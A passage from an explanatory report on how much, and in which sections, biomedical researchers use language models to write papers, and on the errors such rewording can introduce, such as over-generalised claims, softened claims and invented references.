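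Models would have had to restructure the Introductions and Discussions of about a third of the papers, or write those of about a sixth, to produce the whole rise of 15.5 points. For the rise of 11.4 points, the shares would be about a quarter and an eighth. These are rough figures calculated here from the test results, and the proofreading test used abstracts from other fields. Models were surely used in a mixture of ways, but proofreading alone cannot explain the rise in these sections.

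Restructuring still counts as editing, because a person wrote the first version. But a score of 50% could also come from a paper in which a model drafted half of the sentences and changed nothing else. Liu and colleagues therefore say that their estimates cannot show how a particular paper's authors used a model, or how much.

The proofreading test also suggests that light help could contribute to the preprint's 89% for full papers, but could hardly explain traces in 68% of Discussion passages. At about 25 words per sentence, a 255-word passage has about ten sentences and a typical full paper has about 200. If proofreading makes one sentence in 100 look machine-written, a proofread paper will contain about two such sentences, but only about one passage in ten will contain any.

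This argument assumes that proofreading affects marker words in the same way as it affects Liang's estimates, which nobody seems to have tested. The effect will also depend on the request, because a model asked to "improve the flow" will change more of the text than a model asked to correct errors.

If the assumption holds, the gap between Discussion and Methods may partly reflect how much help authors get from a model in each section. The leg-cramp team, for example, might have a model proofread the entire paper but rewrite only the Discussion. Marker words would then be common in the Discussion and rare in the Methods, even though the model had worked on both.

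### How often a detector finds machine-written passages

Detectors such as Pangram look for passages that read as machine-written throughout. Pangram scores overlapping windows of several hundred words, so it can find a machine-written passage in an otherwise human-written paper. Richard She ran it on papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals, leaving out their Methods sections. As a check, Richard She also ran it on 1,000 papers from 2021, and it classified all of them as fully human-written.

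Among papers published in 2025, 12.4% had at least one flagged window. Most of these had only a few flagged windows, surrounded by human-written text. Six of 5,077 papers appeared to be machine-written from beginning to end.

Pangram flagged very few papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and similarly selective journals. In those papers, the flagged windows were almost always in the statement of the study's limitations or the concluding remarks. This is one of the few clues to where authors use models heavily, and it suggests they do so at the end of the Discussion. But the evidence comes from a small number of papers, and it excludes the Methods, so it can't show whether authors use models less heavily in that section.

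The 12.4% is far below the preprint's figure for the same year:

| | Richard She | Holzwarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 13 well-known journals | Open-access papers with four conventional sections |
| Text | Main text without Methods | Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion |
| Evidence of help | At least one window that reads as machine-written | More papers with marker words than earlier years predict |
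| Share in 2025 | 12.4% | 77% |

The two figures cover different sets of journals, which is one of several reasons why subtracting one from the other doesn't show that in 65% of papers a model only edited the text. The three largest sources of papers in the preprint's sample are *Scientific Reports*, *Nature Communications* and *PLoS ONE*, and only *Nature Communications* is among the 13 journals.

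Selective journals also tend to have fewer traces. In the first version of their study of abstracts, Kobak and colleagues estimated that traces appeared in at least 11% of 2024 abstracts across PubMed, 8% in the *Nature* family of journals and 6% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. If the ratios between these figures still held in 2025, the preprint's method would give roughly 40% to 55% for such journals instead of 77%. The choice of journals therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the difference between 77% and 12.4%.

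Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how much a model must contribute before each method detects it. A few reworded sentences can leave a trace in a paper, but they would be too little to make a window of several hundred words read as machine-written. Even a 100-word paragraph drafted entirely by a model might go undetected if the surrounding text were human-written.

In 2025, more windows also had intermediate scores, which were too low for Pangram to flag but higher than before. Richard She favors the explanation that a model drafted the text and people then revised it several times. A model lightly editing human text might produce similar scores. If Richard She is right, some of the papers that a simple subtraction would count as edited began as machine drafts.

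Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a model drafted a flagged passage when it only translated a person's writing. If a Brazilian member of the leg-cramp team writes the Discussion in Portuguese and has a model translate it, all the English wording comes from the model, even though the ideas are human. Evanko and Di Natale, who used Pangram on manuscripts submitted to cancer journals, could not separate drafting from translation or editing. Translation may therefore explain much of why Pangram's rates are higher for papers from South Korea and China.

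The cancer journals are another reason not to treat 12.4% as typical of biomedicine. Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to these journals in 2024, but Richard She found almost no machine-written text in papers published from 2022 to 2024. Publication delays explain some of the difference, since many manuscripts from 2024 appeared in 2025 or later. The cancer journals also rejected manuscripts with flagged text more often, and an abstract is short enough for a model to rewrite completely.

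For abstracts, the results from the detector and the marker words are not so far apart. The preprint's estimate for abstracts is 31% for papers published in 2024 and 53% for those published in 2025, when many of the cancer manuscripts would have come out. The 23% flagged by the detector is between two-fifths and three-quarters of these estimates. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that when authors use a model for an abstract, it often rewords most of the text.

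Richard She also found 18 other papers from 2025 with the same senior authors as the six fully machine-written ones. Pangram classified only two as fully human-written. One was fully machine-written, three were mostly machine-written, eight had several flagged windows and four had a little flagged text. Heavy use of language models therefore seems to be a habit of particular laboratories, although six papers is a small number and these were the most extreme cases in the sample.

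### What researchers report

Surveys can ask about editing and drafting directly. Holzwarth and colleagues list ten surveys with the wording of the relevant answers, and four of these list the two uses separately:

| Respondents | Editing | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 816 researchers, November 2023 to April 2024 | "Fix grammar or rephrase": 50% | "Draft paragraphs from ideas": 21% |
| 2,021 researchers, January to March 2024 | "Proofreading drafts": 17% | "Synthesizing drafts": 16% |
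| 5,229 researchers, polled by *Nature* | "To edit your paper": 28% | "To write the first draft": 8% |
| 226 medical researchers, April to June 2024 | "Revision and editing": 8% | "Writing": 8% |

Editing is about two and a half times as common as drafting in the survey of 816 researchers and three and a half times as common in the *Nature* poll. The survey of 2,021 researchers shows almost no difference, but its term for drafting, "synthesizing drafts", could mean combining drafts that people have already written, which would be closer to editing. The medical researchers reported the two uses equally often, at 8% each, but 8% of such a small sample is only about 18 people.

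The preprint dates the *Nature* poll to March to May 2024, but *Nature* published the results on 14 May 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2025), so the preprint may have the wrong year. Either way, the poll took place well before December 2025, so its respondents could not have been describing the papers behind the 89%.

A poll of researchers also measures something different from a count of papers, because one paper can have several authors. If three authors work on a text and each has an independent 28% chance of using a model to edit it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.72³, or 63%. If each instead has an 8% chance of using a model to draft text, the chance is 22%. In practice, co-authors influence one another, and someone who has used a model once may not use it for every paper. Still, figures of 28% and 8% for researchers are compatible with much higher figures for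 papers.

The Wiley survey's figure of over 70% is from mid-2025, closer in time to the papers in the preprint. Its category, "Writing assistance (copyediting, translation, etc.)", mostly suggests editing, but "etc." could include drafting.

The 70% may not refer to all the researchers surveyed. According to Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025), the survey covered more than 2,400 researchers, and 62% of them used AI for research and publication tasks. Those tasks should include help with writing papers, so the share who used AI for writing should not be higher than 62% among the same people. Only 341 to 557 people answered each of the questions that the preprint cites, so Wiley may have asked only a selected group about writing. If that group was the 62%, the share of all respondents would be about 43%, which is much further from the preprint's 77%.

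A survey by the publisher Elsevier gives a higher figure for drafting. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026) reports that 38% used AI to "write or draft" research papers and reports in 2025. It also reports that 58% of researchers had used AI tools for work and that 61% used AI to find and summarize studies. Because 61% is more than 58%, it must be a share of a smaller group, presumably the researchers who already used AI. If the 38% is a share of that group too, it corresponds to about 22% of all researchers. Some of them may have meant editing, since Evans mentions improved clarity and structure as benefits.

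The most recent large survey, from March 2026, received 10,480 responses from 117 countries or economies, according to the Springer Nature press release *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). A Japanese series for biologists, *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, cites the accompanying white paper as finding that 44.6% of respondents used AI every time or almost every time they polished or edited a paper. The share was 46.8% among researchers with less than three years' experience and 36.1% among those with at least 20, mainly because more of the experienced researchers did not use AI at all.

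The March 2026 figure of 44.6% counts only researchers who habitually used AI for editing, so the share who had ever done so must be higher. There is no equally recent figure for drafting, and the ratio of editing to drafting may have changed since the earlier surveys because newer models can draft better text.

Holzwarth and colleagues quote answers from the ten surveys, but none of these is about a particular section of a paper. Someone who ticks "to write the first draft" may have used a model to draft a whole manuscript or only the paragraph on limitations. A survey could test the gap between Discussion and Methods without relying on marker words by asking authors which sections of their last paper a model edited and which it drafted.

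### What authors tell journals

Some journals ask authors what they used AI for in each manuscript. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues examined 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network medical journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared using AI for 2,257 of them (2.7%), and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that period.

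Authors gave language and editing as a reason in half of the declarations, and content generation and drafting in 8.2%. This six-to-one ratio is higher than in any of the surveys. Authors declared drafting for only about 185 of the 82,829 manuscripts. The researchers used a language model to classify the declared uses, so the boundary between editing and drafting depends partly on how the model interpreted the authors' statements.

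Editing has an even larger share in a later count. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarizes two research letters, one on JAMA Network journals and one on BMJ journals. Authors disclosed AI use at rates of 3.3% to 5.7%, and correcting or refining language made up 68% of the disclosed uses at the JAMA Network.

Published papers mention AI even less often. For *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 in many disciplines and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or 0.1%. The rate reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 and found two disclosures, or 1%, which is similar to the 0.81% in astronomy papers from 2025.

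He and Bu counted only disclosures in the methods or acknowledgements. Some journals ask for disclosure in a separate statement before the references, in the cover letter or in the submission system, so the search may have missed some. The true disclosure rate is probably higher than 0.1%, but it would have to be many times higher to come near any estimate of actual use.

For early 2025, He and Bu conclude that only one in 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use disclosed it. They calculated this ratio by dividing the estimated proportion of AI content by the share of papers with a disclosure. But the first figure is a share of text, not of papers. If many papers contain a little AI text each, there are well over 40 papers with AI text for every disclosure.

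### How exemptions lower the disclosure rate

A paper can have a trace and no disclosure without breaking any rule. According to Richard She, nearly all of the 13 journals require authors to disclose generative AI only when they use it for more than minor copy-editing. At those journals, an author who uses a model to correct verb endings and smooth a few sentences does not have to disclose it.

Suppose that a model copy-edited 50 out of 100 papers and drafted part of another ten, and that authors have to disclose only the drafting. If four of the ten do so, the disclosure rate is 4% and six authors have broken the rule. But anyone comparing that rate with the 60 papers that had help would conclude that 56 authors had concealed it. More light editing widens the gap between use and disclosure, even if everybody follows the rules.

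"Minor" also leaves a lot to the author's judgement. Much of the help that leaves traces probably falls between correcting a preposition, which is clearly minor, and having a model write a Discussion from notes, which clearly isn't. Asking a model to make a paragraph clearer and more concise is one example. He and Bu mention uncertainty about how much use requires disclosure as one reason for the low rates. A trade body for academic publishers has drafted categories to make such disclosures clearer, as STM's *Nature survey on #genAI* explains.

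Exemptions cannot explain every low rate. The JAMA Network asks authors whether they used AI to create or edit their manuscript, but only 2.7% declared any use. Perlis and colleagues consider underreporting likely. The American Association for Cancer Research also requires disclosure, but fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use, according to a *Nature* report quoted by infoDOCKET.

Journal policies on AI may have little effect on what authors disclose. About 70% of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu examined had a policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosing papers came from journals with a policy, about what one would expect if the policies made no difference. This is a weak test, because there are few disclosures and journals publish different numbers of papers.

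Authors may also be more reluctant to disclose drafting than editing. The World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?* reports that 90% of respondents to *Nature*'s poll accepted using AI to edit or translate a paper, but only 65% accepted using it to write all or part of one. Authors who expect a third of their colleagues to disapprove have a reason to call drafting "language editing" or leave it undisclosed.

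The six-to-one ratio in the JAMA Network declarations could therefore be too high, if authors hide drafting more often than editing, or too low, if many consider language help too trivial to mention. The evidence suggests that authors conceal the heaviest use. Richard She checked the six papers that appeared to be fully machine-written and found that none disclosed any AI use, although the journals' policies required disclosure.

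## Why would researchers use language models more for interpretation than for methods?

Researchers may use language models less for Methods because they already have much of the text, find the section easier to write, know things about the experiment that aren't available to a model, or worry more about mistakes there. Different co-authors may also write different sections. The evidence for each explanation is indirect because the surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues list do not cover individual sections. Much of that evidence also predates ChatGPT.

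A good explanation should account for three patterns besides the gap between Discussion and Methods. Results sections have fewer traces of language models than Introductions but more than Methods, Abstracts have about as many as Discussions, and the traces in Methods are uneven.

### Methods text that a lab already has

If the leg-cramp team runs a second trial with the same stretch, it can copy the description from its first paper and change the number of participants. Reusing passages from one's own earlier documents without quotation marks is called text recycling. A paragraph the team wrote in 2019 will contain no traces of a language model unless somebody uses a model to reword it.

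Biomedical researchers reused text in Methods more than in other sections long before ChatGPT. Sun, Errami and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic Characterizations of Text Similarity in Full Text Biomedical Publications*, searched 72,011 full papers in PMC for pairs of similar texts. They counted a pair if its similarity score was at least half the score of a text compared with itself.

| Section | Texts | Similar pairs | Pairs per 100 texts | Pairs with a shared author |
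|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 61,149 | 318 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Methods | 50,360 | 935 | 1.9 | 65% |
| Results and Discussion | 135,062 | 433 | 0.3 | 51% |

Relative to the number of texts, similar pairs were 3.6 times as common in Methods as in Introductions, and 5.8 times as common as in Results and Discussions. Most of the Methods pairs shared an author, compared with fewer than one in 12,000 random pairs of papers, so labs were mainly reusing their own text. The rates are low, but the search could find only close copies between papers in PMC.

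Researchers also consider recycling text more acceptable in Methods. *Text Recycling in STEM Research* (Moskovitz and Hall, 2020) surveyed 200 researchers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), most of them at one American university. Nearly a quarter accepted any amount of recycled text in Methods, while strong majorities ruled it out completely in Results and Discussion. Between 40% and 60% ruled it out in the Abstract and Introduction.

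In one of the survey's scenarios, an adviser suggests that a student copy the description of an instrument from a paper the lab published before the student joined. Half of the faculty members approved, as did a third of the students and postdocs. Moskovitz, who studies scientific writing at Duke University, quotes a researcher who advised a colleague online to do much the same: "I have many papers with basically the same text there." *Replication of the methods section in biosciences papers* (Jia, Tan and Zhang, 2013) surveyed bioscience authors and found that repeating a published description was more common than just citing it or rewriting it completely.

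If Methods sections contain fewer traces because authors reuse old text, descriptions of new steps should contain more traces than copied descriptions. Abstracts should also contain many traces, because authors can't copy a summary of new findings from an old paper. The preprint's estimates fit both expectations.

The difficulty is that this would require a lot of recycled text. If authors used a model on 68% of newly written passages in both sections and on none of the copied ones, they would have to copy 53% of the Methods section to bring its share of model-assisted passages down to 32%.

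Measured recycling is far below that level. In *Text recycling in STEM*, Anson and Moskovitz (2020) compared 400 papers, five from each of 80 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. They found 1,359 recycled sentences, or about three per paper. A typical Methods section in the biomedical preprint has about 50 sentences, so even if all the recycled sentences were there, they would make up about 7% of it. The study does not give figures by section. An earlier paper on the software, *A Text-Analytic Method for Identifying Text Recycling* (2019), explains that its analysis left sections out because some papers lack the conventional structure.

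In Retraction Watch's *What types of researchers are most likely to recycle text?* (2017), Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman describe their study of 922 papers by researchers in the Netherlands. They expected a lot of text recycling in biochemistry because its procedures are standardized, but found "hardly any". However, they counted a paper only if at least 10% of it was recycled, and they excluded reuse that Dutch guidelines allow. In a biomedical paper of typical length, 10% is about 490 words, or nearly two-fifths of the Methods, so a lab could copy a third of its Methods section in every paper without being counted.

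Anson and Moskovitz will have missed some reuse because they compared only papers from the same grant. Labs can also adapt text from older papers, protocols and grant proposals, and over 90% of the researchers in Moskovitz and Hall's survey accepted recycling from one's own proposals. Authors also have less to compose when they follow an old text closely without copying its sentences. Recycling therefore probably saves more writing than the 7% suggests, but it is unlikely to replace half of a typical Methods section.

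Recycling text can even give authors a reason to use a language model. A researcher quoted in *Reuse in STEM research writing* copies text from one paper to the next, highlights it, and "massages" the wording before submission. According to Science Editor (2023), journal editors often ask authors to reword recycled passages, which is especially hard in Methods and for people writing in a second language. Catriona Fennell of Elsevier, quoted in *Text-Based Plagiarism in Scientific Publishing*, said that authors have a limited number of ways to describe running a gel. A model can immediately supply another wording. If many authors use models this way, recycled passages may contain more traces of language models than new ones.

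Researchers could check this by sorting Methods passages into copied and new ones and estimating the share with traces of language models in each group. *An observational analysis of the trope*, a study of standard wording in the statistical sections of *PLOS ONE* papers, classed text as boilerplate if it contained at least 90% of the words in a given passage. Applying the same measure to a lab's earlier papers would find most close copies.

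Only 46% of passages in Results have a trace of a language model, compared with 59% in Introductions. Text recycling does not explain this difference, because authors recycle Introductions more than Results. They rarely recycle Results, and most consider it unacceptable, so nearly all of that text should be new.

### Arguing in a second language

In 2010, a team asked Spanish researchers with doctorates to rate how hard they found each part of a paper to write, from 1 (no difficulty) to 5 (a lot). *Spanish researchers' perceived difficulty writing research articles for English-medium journals* (Moreno, Rey-Rocha and colleagues, 2012) reports the ratings from the 742 who had published in both Spanish and English. The last column of the table repeats the preprint's equal-length figures for December 2025.

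| Part | In Spanish | In English | In English, natural and exact sciences only | Passages with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 1.98 | 3.43 | 3.36 | 68% |
| Introduction | 1.75 | 2.95 | 2.81 | 59% |
| Results | 1.72 | 2.82 | 2.62 | 46% |
| Methods | 1.63 | 2.52 | 2.21 | 32% |
| Abstract | 1.66 | 2.66 | 2.62 | 67% |

The four main sections rank in the same order in every column. Four sections can be ordered in 24 ways, so a match by chance is unlikely. The match suggests that researchers use models most where they find writing hardest, although the ratings come from one country and were 15 years old when the papers in the preprint appeared.

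Writing in English added 1.45 points to the difficulty of the Discussion but only 0.89 points to the difficulty of the Methods. Moreno and colleagues argue that weak English should affect all sections about equally, so something else must make the Discussion harder. They suggest that Spanish academic culture encourages less open criticism of earlier work, and that authors carry this habit into English, where journals expect them to take a position. The survey did not test this hypothesis directly. English proficiency and publishing experience together accounted for only 24% of the variation in how hard respondents found English Discussions.

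The Discussion was also the hardest section to write in Spanish, so language is only part of the problem. In *Investigation on the acquisition of scientific competences during medical studies*, a doctoral candidate recalls that the introduction and methods were "very easy" to write and the analysis of results and discussion "much harder". Other participants also struggled with the Discussion, which requires a good overview of the topic and an evaluation of the findings, so native speakers may want help with it too.

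By contrast, the US Office of Research Integrity's guidance on recycling describes summarizing other people's work in a literature review as "arguably a less complex writing task" than writing a Methods section. The ratings by 742 authors are better evidence of what authors find hard, but a precise account of a new procedure can still be hard to write.

Second-language authors have reasons to use a model for Methods too. Zhang, Eto and Cui (2025), in *Linguistic challenges of writing papers in English for scholarly publication*, surveyed 732 Chinese academics in science and engineering, most of them master's students. Their greatest difficulty was constructing sentences, followed by choosing words and linking ideas. All of these difficulties also arise when describing a procedure, such as a calf stretch. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that papers from non-English-speaking countries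 also had larger rises in machine-written sentences in Methods and Results, though at a lower level than in Introductions and Discussions.

If the difficulty of writing in a second language were the main cause of the gap between Discussion and Methods, the gap should be much smaller among native speakers. The preprint's country estimates cannot test this because they cover full papers rather than individual sections. Estimates by section for each country would help, but they would not be conclusive because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many researchers in English-speaking countries are not native speakers.

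Abstracts are the clearest exception to this explanation. The Spanish researchers found them easier to write than Introductions and Discussions, yet Abstracts have about as many traces as Discussions. The difficulty of writing in English also doesn't obviously explain why traces in Methods are patchy.

### Tasks that suit a language model

Liang and colleagues suggest that the figures for computer science abstracts may be high because language models are good at summarizing, which "might inspire scholars to use the tool for writing abstracts". They did not test this explanation.

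The idea is plausible because everything that belongs in an Abstract is already in the manuscript. The leg-cramp team can paste in its paper and ask for 250 words. It can't do the same for the Methods, because somebody has to tell the model that participants stretched against a wall for 30 seconds. Listing the position, the duration and the number of repetitions is already most of the work of writing that section.

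A model's lack of knowledge about the experiment limits drafting much more than editing. A model can correct a Methods paragraph that a person has written without knowing how the experiment was done, and most of the traces probably come from editing. Missing knowledge would explain a large gap between the two sections only if authors often had models write substantial parts of their Discussions. A model can write a convincing paragraph about limitations in general, even though it doesn't know which limitation worried the team.

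If researchers use models less for methods because the models lack information about the study, the gap should shrink as researchers begin to supply their protocols, analysis code and laboratory notes. The gap, measured by odds, stayed about the same or grew between 2024 and the end of 2025. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since few labs may have been supplying these materials when they wrote these papers.

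Authors may also polish the Abstract most because it is the most widely read part. Time pressure may be another reason. In Liang's data from computer science, first authors who had posted at least three preprints in a year had a larger share of machine-written sentences in their abstracts than those who had posted fewer (22.9% against 20.0%). But the gap was almost the same in introductions (20.9% against 17.8%), so time pressure, if it explains the gap, does not seem to affect abstracts in particular.

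### The cost of a mistake

If a model changes "three times" to "in three sessions", the leg-cramp team's Methods section describes a different trial. But the team may see changing "may calm overactive nerves" to "could reduce nerve excitability" in the Discussion as only a matter of style. Authors who think this way would avoid using models for their Methods and feel safer using them for the Discussion.

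This explanation is a plausible conjecture. It would take a survey or interviews to show that researchers think this way when they decide which paragraphs to give to a model.

The simplest version of this explanation also fits the other sections poorly. Traces are more common in Results than in Methods, even though Results sections are full of numbers and a wrong confidence interval is as much a factual mistake as a wrong dose. They are even more common in Abstracts, which contain the paper's most important numbers.

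Perhaps authors care about how easily they can check the text. They can check the numbers in an Abstract against the rest of the paper in a few minutes, and those in the Results against the tables. A wrong incubation time in the Methods may be obvious only to the person who did the experiment. Adding this makes the explanation fit all the sections, but almost any explanation could be made to fit five numbers with enough additions.

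If authors fear mistakes, traces could also appear in only some parts of Methods. For example, a cautious author might let a model rewrite the paragraph on ethical approval but not the one on doses.

But authors already take a similar risk when they recycle text. The Office of Research Integrity notes that researchers rarely repeat a method exactly from one experiment to the next, so anyone who copies a Methods section has to find and change every detail that differs. Authors may still trust their own changes more than a model's.

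### Who writes which section

Large teams often share the writing. Liu and colleagues assume that the first author usually drafts the manuscript and the corresponding author oversees and refines it, but they did not observe who wrote what.

They found that machine-written text increased more for junior than for senior corresponding authors, in both English-speaking and other countries. Among first authors in non-English-speaking countries, seniority made almost no difference. They cautiously suggest that these first authors benefit from a model whatever their rank, because writing the first draft exposes them to the language barrier, but the results don't show who writes the Methods section.

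The division of labour could cause the gap between sections only if the people who write Methods use models less than those who write Discussions, and the reverse seems at least as likely. If students write up the procedures they carried out and senior colleagues shape the argument, the larger increases for junior researchers would raise the figure for Methods.

The preprint's whole-section figures are also evidence against a strict division of the writing by section. If different people wrote the four main sections and each decided independently whether to use a model, 98% of papers would have a trace in at least one section (1 − 0.37 × 0.46 × 0.42 × 0.22). The estimate is 89%, with a standard error of three points, so traces seem to cluster in the same papers. This could be because one person often runs several sections through a model, or because colleagues in the same lab have similar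 habits.

Shared writing more easily explains why only parts of a Methods section show traces of a language model. A statistician may write one paragraph, a technician another and a student the rest, and only one of them may use a model.

### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Results between Introduction and Methods | High figure for Abstracts | Patchy traces in Methods | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
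| Recycled text | No | Yes | Yes | Counts and opinions by section, from before ChatGPT |
| Difficulty of writing, especially in English | Yes | No | No | Ratings by section, from before ChatGPT |
| Fit to the task | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | A suggestion by Liang and colleagues |
| Cost of a mistake | Only if ease of checking matters | Only if ease of checking matters | Yes | Conjecture |
| Division of labour | Unclear | No | Yes | Assumed writing roles |

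Recycling is the only explanation that is supported by measurements and accounts for both the high figure for Abstracts and the patchy traces in Methods. Difficulty best explains the order of the four main sections. Both explanations could be true, since a researcher can copy the description of a routine procedure and then ask a model for help with a difficult argument.

Even together, these reasons don't fully explain the result for Abstracts. The Spanish researchers in the natural and exact sciences rated Abstracts and Results equally difficult, at 2.62, and authors have to write both afresh for every paper. Yet 67% of Abstracts have a trace, compared with 46% of Results sections. This may be because models are good at summarizing, because authors take care over the most widely read part of a paper, or both. The marker words also come from a study of abstracts, so they may be better at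 revealing a model's help there.

If marker words miss some of the help with Methods, the gap between the sections is smaller than it appears, and less recycling would be enough to explain it. If the true shares were, say, 70% for the Discussion and 50% for the Methods, authors would need to copy about 29% of their Methods text to produce the whole gap, instead of 53%. They would need to copy even less if they also asked for less help with the new parts of the Methods because they found those parts easier to write.

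## What can go wrong when a model rewords each section?

There is little evidence that researchers use language models most where they do least harm. A model can widen a claim in the Abstract or Discussion, add an invented reference to the Introduction, or change a number in the Methods or Results. Invented references seem to be the only one of these mistakes that researchers have counted in published biomedical papers. The evidence for the others comes from experiments, most of them small or on other kinds of text.

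The Japanese series *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* links the spread of AI in research to how easily people notice its mistakes. Anyone who reads a corrected sentence can tell whether the English has improved, but readers have to search to find out that a reference doesn't exist, and they need to know the field to notice a plausible error about the subject. Some mistakes become apparent only when somebody does the experiment. The series compares whole tasks, such as editing and laboratory work, but the argument could extend to sections of a paper, since mistakes in the Methods can be especially hard to spot.

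When a model changes the meaning of a sentence in the Discussion, the change is hard to notice because the new sentence may read better than the old one. Monnerat advises researchers to keep conclusions and implications "100% Human".

Passages with a trace of a language model make up a higher percentage of the Discussion than of the Results, but the Results have slightly more words in such passages because they are longer. Multiplying each section's median length by its equal-length figure for December 2025 gives about 850 words in the Results, 800 in the Discussion, 400 in the Methods and 350 in the Introduction. By this rough calculation, slightly more than half of the text in these passages is in the Methods and Results, which report procedures and data.

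### Wider claims in the Abstract and Discussion

The largest experiment on changed meaning tested summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those studied, put a past result into the present tense, or recommended an action. If the leg-cramp team wrote "participants who stretched had fewer cramps", then "stretching reduces cramps" and "older adults should stretch before bed" would count as generalized.

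The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion, and how many of the newer models' summaries of them did.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
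| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Four models were tested with and without a request for accuracy, which helped one and made the other three worse. One original abstract reported that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period.

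Human summarizers did better. The team compared full-article summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were in wide use when authors wrote many of the December 2025 papers, so these results are relevant to the models behind the traces. They are less relevant to rewording. Summarizing a paper resembles drafting its Abstract, but there is less reason to leave anything out when editing one paragraph. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some may have been. Authors generalize too. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary science journals, 88 already had a generalized conclusion.

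If a model leaves a study's limitations out when it rewords an Abstract, the consequences could be serious, since many people read nothing else. A doctor who reads only "stretching reduces cramps" won't learn that the trial had 60 participants who knew which group they were in.

Published abstracts may also have become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into use. Cautious words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. That is about one fewer cautious word in every nine 250-word abstracts. The drop is consistent with models removing caution, but the field or its habits may have changed for other reasons, and medical abstracts may not show the same drop.

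### Editing can also weaken a claim

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in an editing experiment. Twelve models revised 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT. Each model saw only the paragraph and a sentence about its place in the paper. Another model then checked whether each claim in the original had survived, and whether the revision contained qualifications that the original did not support.

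The wording of the request strongly affected how much the models qualified claims. When the researchers asked only for polishing, the models added almost no unsupported qualifications. In the main comparison of prompts, which used six models, they softened 3% to 11% of the authors' claims when asked to polish, and 14% to 33% when asked to make the paragraph withstand review or address a reviewer's likely concerns. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning review, also produced many extra qualifications.

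GPT-6-astra weakened claims the most. When asked to make paragraphs hold up under peer review, it softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, meaning that the new text explicitly denied or withdrew them. No other model retracted more than 1%. When the models reviewed the paragraphs themselves and then revised them to address their own criticisms, three recent GPT versions retracted between 11% and 25% of the claims.

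Many of these changes were improvements. Two PhD students checked 58 claims, most of which GPT-6-astra appeared to have withdrawn, against the full papers. They found that the model had changed 48. Both considered 28 of the changes warranted and ten unnecessary, and they disagreed or were unsure about the other ten. All 20 changes to claims that both students found overstated or contradicted were warranted. The qualifications that the model added were less useful. Of 60 that the students checked, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

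Redundant caution can also cause problems for readers. Four other PhD students read GPT-6-astra's polished and reviewer-oriented versions of 20 paragraphs. They found the reviewer-oriented versions harder to read and rated the authors' certainty at 3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for the polished versions. But two AI reviewers gave the reviewer-oriented versions higher scores. Authors who use AI reviews to choose between drafts could therefore end up with uninformative caveats.

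This problem was probably small in the December 2025 papers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were available when authors wrote most of those papers, added almost no unsupported qualifications even when asked to prepare a paragraph for review, though they softened about 15% of the claims. However, the experiment used computer science paragraphs, and a model might treat a claim about a drug differently from one about an algorithm.

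A different request may push claims the other way. In a preliminary test, *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave models cautious paragraphs with supporting data, both invented for the test, and asked for a version "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A revision counted as drifting if it gained unsupported numbers or promotional terms, or lost cautious words. Even with instructions to stay within the evidence, 60% to 63% of revisions drifted. The instructions eliminated added superlatives, so the remaining drift was new numbers or lost caution. Because the scoring counted words, a revision that expressed the same caution differently could have counted as drift.

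If the leg-cramp team gave a model the sentence "Stretching may calm overactive nerves", the model could strengthen the claim when asked to make it compelling, or weaken it when asked to protect it from reviewers' criticism. Nobody has shown how often either change reaches a published Discussion.

### Invented references and similar Introductions

The clearest evidence of harm concerns references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million papers from PMC's Open Access Subset, the source of the preprint's sample, and published their results as a letter to *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, an automated system compared the details of each reference with the database record for its identifier. After filtering out likely false alarms, it searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google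 Scholar for the remaining suspicious references.

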